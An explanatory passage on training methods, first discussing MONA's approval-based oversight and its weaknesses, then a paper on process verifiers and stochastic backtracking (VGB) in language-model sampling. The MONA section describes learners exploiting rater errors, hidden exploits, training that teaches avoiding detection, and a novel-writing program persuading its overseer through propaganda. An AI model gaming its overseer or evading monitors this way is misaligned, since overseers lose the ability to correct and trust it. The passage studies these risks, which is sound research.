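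The size of a step matters for ordinary rating errors too. Suppose the same rater scores the twenty-step task in four blocks of five actions, with the all-careful block 0.011 too low and every other block 0.011 too high. Each hasty action lowers a block's true value by 0.02, so a block with one hasty action scores 0.002 higher than the all-careful block, while a block with two scores 0.018 lower. The learner is therefore hasty once per block and loses 0.08 instead of 0.40. Smaller steps leave less room for an exploit inside a step, but they require more judgements, and each judgement concerns a smaller difference. The forecast doesn't become easier, since it still has to cover the rest of the task. If larger blocks increased the overseer's errors, the advantage of scoring in blocks would shrink or disappear.

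### What the overseer can't foresee

MONA also fails to teach good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, at first looked like a blunder to top players. An overseer would have given it low approval, so MONA would probably never have taught it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, whose exploits developers could still find and correct. They recommend it where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor. Ordinary training against such a monitor may teach a learner to avoid detection rather than behave well.

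Richard Ngo questioned the whole approach in 2020, and one of his objections concerns this drawback. When a program sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before rewarding the program, but an overseer who gives approval has to predict the reply. Defenders of approval answer that some effects take decades, so somebody has to predict them, and that an overseer can use AI assistance to do so. An overseer could also wait and then rate each action in light of what happened, but approval based on outcomes has the weakness seen in the loan experiment.

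Another objection is mathematical. Any approval function $M(s,a)$ is the optimal action value for some reward, namely

$$r(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward leads to the same best policy as one-step training on $M$, so one-step training is not safer in itself. Its defenders accept this equivalence but don't think it settles the question, because nobody would write down that reward. They think people make less dangerous mistakes when judging actions than when defining rewards. They cite a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect points, which a person judging each turn would not have approved. Ngo's side can reply that a person handing out the rewards wouldn't have rewarded the circling either.

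Both sides agree that one-step training can produce far-sighted reasoning. If approval depends on distant effects, a learner can score well by predicting them. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith similarly argues that short episodes designed to produce long-term optimisation also make long-term goals more likely.

The objection most relevant to rater errors came from Filan, who put it to Lindner. A program writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer rates each paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. If the program is heading for a book that contains persuasive propaganda in favour of AI, an overseer who imagines that book in enough detail may be persuaded by it, or may expect it to sell, and will then approve the first paragraph. The later text has influenced the rating before the program has written it. Ngo argues that this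 is hard to avoid, because an overseer who can't foresee the later steps in such detail can't supervise difficult work either. To approve a particular bolt for a rocket, the overseer has to know where it will go months later.

In the interview, Lindner argued for MONA on the general ground that the early steps of an exploit usually look odd to a person, so they score lower than honest steps even if the person has no idea what they are for. Others have argued that an exploit would need many separate approvals to go wrong in the same direction. If errors were independent and favoured the wrong move half the time, ten wrong moves in a row would happen about once in a thousand attempts. But in the novel example, each rating comes from the same imagined book, so the overseer makes the same mistake at every paragraph, and ten wrong approvals are hardly less likely than one. No experiment with MONA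 has tested this kind of overseer. The simulated overseer in the gridworld never valued the second box, and its errors were unrelated to the camera.

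## Do errors in step-by-step verifiers compound in language models?

A process verifier is a model that scores a language model's partial outputs by how likely they are to end well, much as a human overseer might approve a novel paragraph by paragraph. Developers can train the language model on these scores, or leave it unchanged and use the scores to steer it as it writes. The verifier may make thousands of judgements about a single text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) showed that small errors in these judgements can build up over a long text, and that a program can prevent much of this by sometimes deleting what it has written.

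### A value function for unfinished text

Let $y_{1:h}$ be the first $h$ tokens of a text with $H$ tokens, and let $\pi_0$ be the language model, here called the base model. A finished text gets a score $\tau\ge0$, for example 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The verifier estimates

$$V(y_{1:h})=\mathbb{E}^{\pi_0}\big[\tau(y_{1:H})\mid y_{1:h}\big],$$

the average final score when the base model writes the rest. The base model therefore plays the part of AggreVaTe's teacher, and developers often train the verifier in a similar way, by fitting a network $\hat V$ to the scores of texts that the base model has finished.

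Rohatgi and colleagues want to draw texts from the distribution

$$\pi^{\star}(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\tau(y).$$

With a pass-or-fail score, this distribution is the base model's distribution restricted to texts that pass, so it keeps the base model's variety. A developer could sample from it by generating whole texts and discarding those that fail. But if each token has a one-in-three chance of making the text fail, a 20-token text passes only about once in 3,300 attempts.

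*Action-level sampling* uses the verifier to avoid this waste. It picks each next token with probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(y_{1:h}).$$

If the verifier is exact, the result is exactly $\pi^{\star}$, because the probability of the next token under $\pi^{\star}$ is $\pi_0(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})$ times $V(y_{1:h})/V(y_{1:h-1})$.

A search that always keeps the highest-scoring partial texts can fail even with an exact verifier. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, each 0 or 1, and the base model picks them at random. A text that starts with 1 always scores about 0.002. A text that starts with 0 scores 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and otherwise scores nothing. Texts that start with 0 therefore average only about 0.001, so a search that keeps the best 512 partial texts at each step drops all of them and ends with a score of about 0.002. Sampling from $\pi^{\star}$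 gives a score of 1 a third of the time.

### A slight preference for one token

Rohatgi and colleagues' simplest example of failure uses three tokens, a, b and c, which the base model picks with equal probability. A text passes if it contains no c, so $\pi^{\star}$ picks a and b equally often. The verifier scores any partial text ending in a at $1+\varepsilon$ times the correct value and is otherwise exact. Action-level sampling then picks a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$, which is 52.4% for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

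They measure the damage with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table gives approximate values for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Tokens $H$ | Expected a's under $\pi^{\star}$ | Expected a's with the verifier | Standard deviation under $\pi^{\star}$ | Total variation distance |
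|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to $H$, while the random variation in their number grows in proportion to $\sqrt H$. The ratio of surplus to variation therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt H$, which makes the surplus easier to detect, and the distance is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ until it approaches 1.

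The $2\varepsilon H$ bound for a greedy learner grows faster because it measures lost reward, which adds up from step to step. In the three-token example, every text still passes, so no reward is lost. The errors do change which passing texts the program writes, and this matters if the developer wants varied test cases or an unbiased sample of solutions.

A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, connects the two rates. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. It adds up over tokens and comes to about $\varepsilon^2H/8$ in this example, and the total variation distance behaves like its square root. When developers penalise a model for moving away from the base model, their loss relative to the best policy is a multiple of this divergence, so it grows linearly with $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues put this loss at order $\varepsilon H$ for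 small errors in one example, but their proof includes only the overrated token, whose probability rises, and omits the tokens whose probabilities fall. With all the tokens included, the loss for small errors is order $\varepsilon^2H$, which is smaller but still linear in $H$.

The general upper bound in the paper is also looser than it needs to be. It limits the distance to $H\sqrt{2\log(1+\varepsilon)}$ when every score is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth. A standard inequality for reweighted distributions limits each token's divergence to $\tfrac12\log^2(1+\varepsilon)$, and adding these up gives

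$$\text{distance}\le\tfrac12\sqrt H\,\log(1+\varepsilon).$$

So for action-level sampling, no verifier with errors of this size can do worse than the $\sqrt H$ rate.

### A verifier that is one step late

In the other failure, the verifier's values are correct but one token late, so each partial text gets the value it had before its last token was added. Each token is 0 or 1, the base model picks tokens at random, and the reward is the share of 1s. With the penalty Rohatgi and colleagues chose for diverging from the base model, the best policy picks 1 about 73% of the time.

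All candidates for the next token then get the same score, even though every score is within a factor of two of the truth. Action-level sampling therefore reproduces the base model, and 50% of the tokens are 1s. After subtracting the penalty, the best policy earns 0.62 and the base model earns 0.50.

This kind of delay is plausible in practice, because a complete sentence or line of code is often easier to judge than half of one. Once the program has written another token, the scores show whether the previous one was good, but a program that only moves forward can no longer change it.

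### When the verifier agrees with itself

Neither failure can occur if the verifier is consistent, meaning that its score for a partial text equals the average of its scores after the next token:

$$\hat V(y_{1:h-1})=\sum_{y_h}\pi_0(y_h\mid y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(y_{1:h}).$$

A consistent verifier is the exact value function for its own score of the finished text, so action-level sampling draws exactly from the distribution that score defines. The only remaining error is in judging whole texts, so the distance from $\pi^{\star}$ doesn't grow with $H$. Treating the whole text as one action in the bound above limits this distance to $\tfrac12\log(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than 0.05 for a 10% error.

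The verifier that overrates "a" is inconsistent because its bonus disappears as soon as another token follows. The program can therefore collect a new bonus at every step. A consistent verifier with the same bias would have to keep all the bonuses. It would overrate a text of 100 a's by a factor of about $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, so its errors would no longer be small.

Training a verifier with squared error doesn't ensure consistency. A developer can guarantee consistency by training a second language model and defining the verifier's scores from the ratio of the two models' token probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier findings that such implicit verifiers guide individual tokens better than explicit ones, though implicit verifiers may be harder to train.

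### Backtracking at random

For verifiers that aren't consistent, Rohatgi and colleagues propose value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB). It treats all partial texts as a tree, with the empty text at the root and finished texts at the leaves, and walks up and down it.

1. The program starts with the empty text.
2. It gives each possible next token the weight $\pi_0(y_{h+1}\mid y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h+1})$, as in action-level sampling.
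3. It gives the option of deleting the last token the weight $\hat V(y_{1:h})$. The empty text has nothing to delete, and a finished text allows only deletion.
4. With probability 1/2 it does nothing. Otherwise it picks one of the options with probability proportional to its weight.
5. After a fixed number of moves it stops. If the text isn't finished, the program starts again.

The three-token task with $H=2$ shows how this corrects an error. Suppose the verifier scores the partial text "a" as 1 instead of its true value, 2/3, and scores everything else correctly. The table gives the probability of each move when the program doesn't stay where it is.

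| Current text | Delete last token | Add a | Add b | Add c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| a | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| b | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| aa, ab, ba or bb | 100% | – | – | – |

VGB enters the overrated branch more often, but it also backs out of it more often. After a long walk, it is equally likely to be at aa, ab, ba or bb. Action-level sampling would produce aa and ab 30% of the time each, and ba and bb 20% each.

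In the long run, the walk crosses each branch of the tree equally often in both directions. How often it crosses a branch depends on $\pi_0$ and the verifier's score at the branch's lower end. A finished text $y$ touches only one branch and is at its lower end, where the score is the final score $\tau(y)$. The long-run probability of $y$ is therefore proportional to $\pi_0(y)\tau(y)$, as intended, whatever the scores of the partial texts.

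Backtracking also uses information that arrives late. With the delayed verifier, the program deletes a 0 in the middle of a text about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time.

VGB generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for a similar problem. They wanted to draw random solutions to a puzzle using a program that could only estimate how many solutions remained after each choice, without letting its errors compound.

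### What the guarantee requires

Suppose every score of a partial text is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth and the final scores are exact. Ignoring logarithmic factors, VGB then needs on the order of

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$$

moves per run to get as close to $\pi^{\star}$ as the developer wants. A run ends with a finished text with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$, so the program needs on the order of $H$ runs and $H^3$ moves in total. A version that stays longer at finished texts needs only about $H^2$ in total. In this theorem, a worse verifier makes the program slower but doesn't make its output less accurate.

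Making $H^2$ moves takes considerable computation. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that is a million moves, compared with 1,000 steps for action-level sampling. But generating whole texts and discarding failures is far worse for long texts that rarely pass, because the number of attempts can grow exponentially with $H$.

Exact final scores are realistic when a program can run tests or check a proof, but not when a rater judges an essay. If the final scores are also off by a factor of at most $\kappa$, VGB's long-run distribution gives each text a probability within a factor $\kappa^2$ of the right one. If final scores are within 10% of the truth, that factor is 1.21 for texts of any length. Backtracking stops errors about partial texts from building up, but a rater's systematic mistakes about finished texts still affect the output.

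A trained verifier is unlikely to be accurate on every possible text. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove another theorem that limits only the average relative error, in both directions, on texts drawn from $\pi^{\star}$. It doesn't require exact final scores, but it promises much less. Except for a fraction $\delta$ of the texts that $\pi^{\star}$ would produce, VGB produces each text with at least

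$$\frac{\delta}{48H(1+\varepsilon)^2}$$

times its probability under $\pi^{\star}$. With $H=20$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, a good text could be almost 12,000 times rarer than it should be. The number of moves also grows as $H^5/\delta^4$. The guarantee is still useful in principle, because a developer with a reliable final check can generate many texts and keep the best. Action-level sampling can't offer even this much, since in both failure examples it makes half of the texts under $\pi^{\star}$ exponentially rarer than they should be.

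### Errors that look small in training

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that several more familiar limits on the verifier's error aren't enough for any efficient method.

- **Average relative error on the base model's texts.** If the base model almost never writes the kind of opening that good texts need, the verifier can be useless after such openings and still have a tiny average error.
- **Absolute error.** Suppose only one text of 100 binary tokens passes. A verifier that gives 0 to everything in the first half is off by less than $10^{-15}$ in all but one place, the 50-token opening of the right text, where the true value is still only about $10^{-15}$. Finding that opening by trial would take around $10^{15}$ attempts.
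- **Mean squared error of the logarithm of the score.** This can be small on both the base model's texts and those of $\pi^{\star}$ while the verifier says nothing about how to continue half of the good texts.

The absolute-error example is consistent with the $2\varepsilon H$ bound for greedy learners. That bound compares the learner with its teacher, which here is a base model that passes once in $2^{100}$ attempts and is easy to match. But the learner in the example is meant to do far better than the base model, so the verifier has to distinguish values that are all close to zero.

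A bound on the verifier's absolute error can be enough if it is small compared with the base model's average score on the task. If a developer knows that average and adds a small multiple of it to every verifier score, the verifier meets the condition of the average-error theorem. Without this addition, a promising text could get a score of zero, and VGB would never visit it.

### Tests on small tasks

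In the experiments, VGB stops at the first finished text, which saves time but loses the exact guarantee. In the two-token example, this rule would produce aa and ab about 27% of the time each, and ba and bb about 23% each, so it removes only part of the bias.

Rohatgi and colleagues trained verifiers for the three-token task on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 completed texts, with lengths from 5 to 10. Over ten repetitions, VGB's output had a lower KL divergence from $\pi^{\star}$ than action-level sampling's output did, and VGB's advantage grew with length. The number of moves it made grew roughly as $H^2$ with the best-trained verifiers and possibly much faster with the others.

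One test of VGB used a parity task designed to produce a late verifier through ordinary training. The text consists of 8 to 10 blocks of four or five bits. The last bit of each block is 1 if the earlier bits contain an odd number of 1s, and the text passes only if every block ends in 0. Neural networks are slow to learn to tell odd from even, so for much of training the verifier couldn't judge the bit that decided whether a block passed, but it recognised a mistake one bit later. A program that only moves forward then gets each block right half the time, and gets ten in a row right about once in 1,000 attempts. VGB can delete the wrong bits and try again. With verifiers from all but the earliest stages of training, VGB found passing texts in less actual computing time than action-level sampling, and its advantage grew with the number of blocks.

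The bracket task used a small transformer trained on balanced strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square and 20% round. The experimenters gave it an unusual opening of 16 round brackets, which it completed correctly 2.8% of the time. They trained a verifier on 10,000 completions, then drew 3,000 more with each method, without giving the methods exact final scores. Best-of-8 generates eight candidates for each token and keeps the one with the highest score. Block sampling generates 32 candidates of four tokens each and picks one with probability proportional to its score.

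| Method | Correct | Different correct strings | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Action-level sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best-of-8 | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Block sampling | 64.5% | 140 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

None of the tested settings of best-of-$N$ or block sampling matched VGB on both accuracy and variety, though VGB didn't have the highest accuracy or the most variety. VGB took 23 times as many steps as action-level sampling. The version with momentum, which changes direction less often, took a fifth as many steps as plain VGB.

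A further test used twelve unusual openings and exact final scores, and compared the positions of the opening brackets in the completed strings. VGB was closer to the correct distribution than action-level sampling for all twelve openings. The version with momentum was faster but only about as accurate as action-level sampling. Generating strings until one was correct gives the exact distribution, and for two of the twelve openings it also took fewer steps than VGB.

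The results on real code were mixed. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, wrote test cases of up to 32 tokens for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB's error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for action-level sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. Action-level sampling had the lower error on the types of object in the lists, but the difference was within the standard error. The share of different test cases was almost the same, at 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for action-level sampling. VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the verifier received the language model's internal state at the last token only, instead of an average over the text so far.

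The same language model also had to write a sentence without the letter e, which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 ordinary attempts. The experimenters used a fixed rule instead of a trained verifier, giving a partial text a positive score if it contained no e and zero otherwise. With this rule, action-level sampling just blocks the letter. It couldn't go back and change an earlier word, so one of its sentences mentions "hamburgars". A second language model judged VGB's sentences more coherent on average.

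### Larger models and other verifiers

None of these experiments used a generator with more than half a billion parameters or a text longer than about 50 tokens. They show that backtracking can correct a trained verifier's errors, but not that it is worth the extra computation when a large model writes a long proof. A better base model makes fewer mistakes to correct, but small errors can accumulate more over a longer text.

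Other work uses backtracking mainly to save computation. *Improving Test-Time Search for LLMs with Backtracking Against In-Context Value Verifiers* uses a process verifier to find the problematic step in an attempted solution, then backtracks before spending more tokens on that attempt. The goal is to find a correct answer, whereas VGB is also meant to preserve the variety of the base model's outputs.

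Multiplying step scores can also compound errors. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) multiplies the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. If every estimate is 2% too high, the product for 50 steps is too high by a factor of about 2.7. This factor would grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though each step score would look accurate by itself.

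*Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies verifiers that accept or reject each step of a solution. Wrongly rejecting a correct step may make the system answer "I don't know", while wrongly accepting a faulty one may lead to a wrong answer. The paper also connects false rejections to behaviour cloning. If training stopped at the first false rejection, it would never cover the later steps, so the training algorithm continues along the solution until it reaches a wrongly accepted step or the first real mistake.
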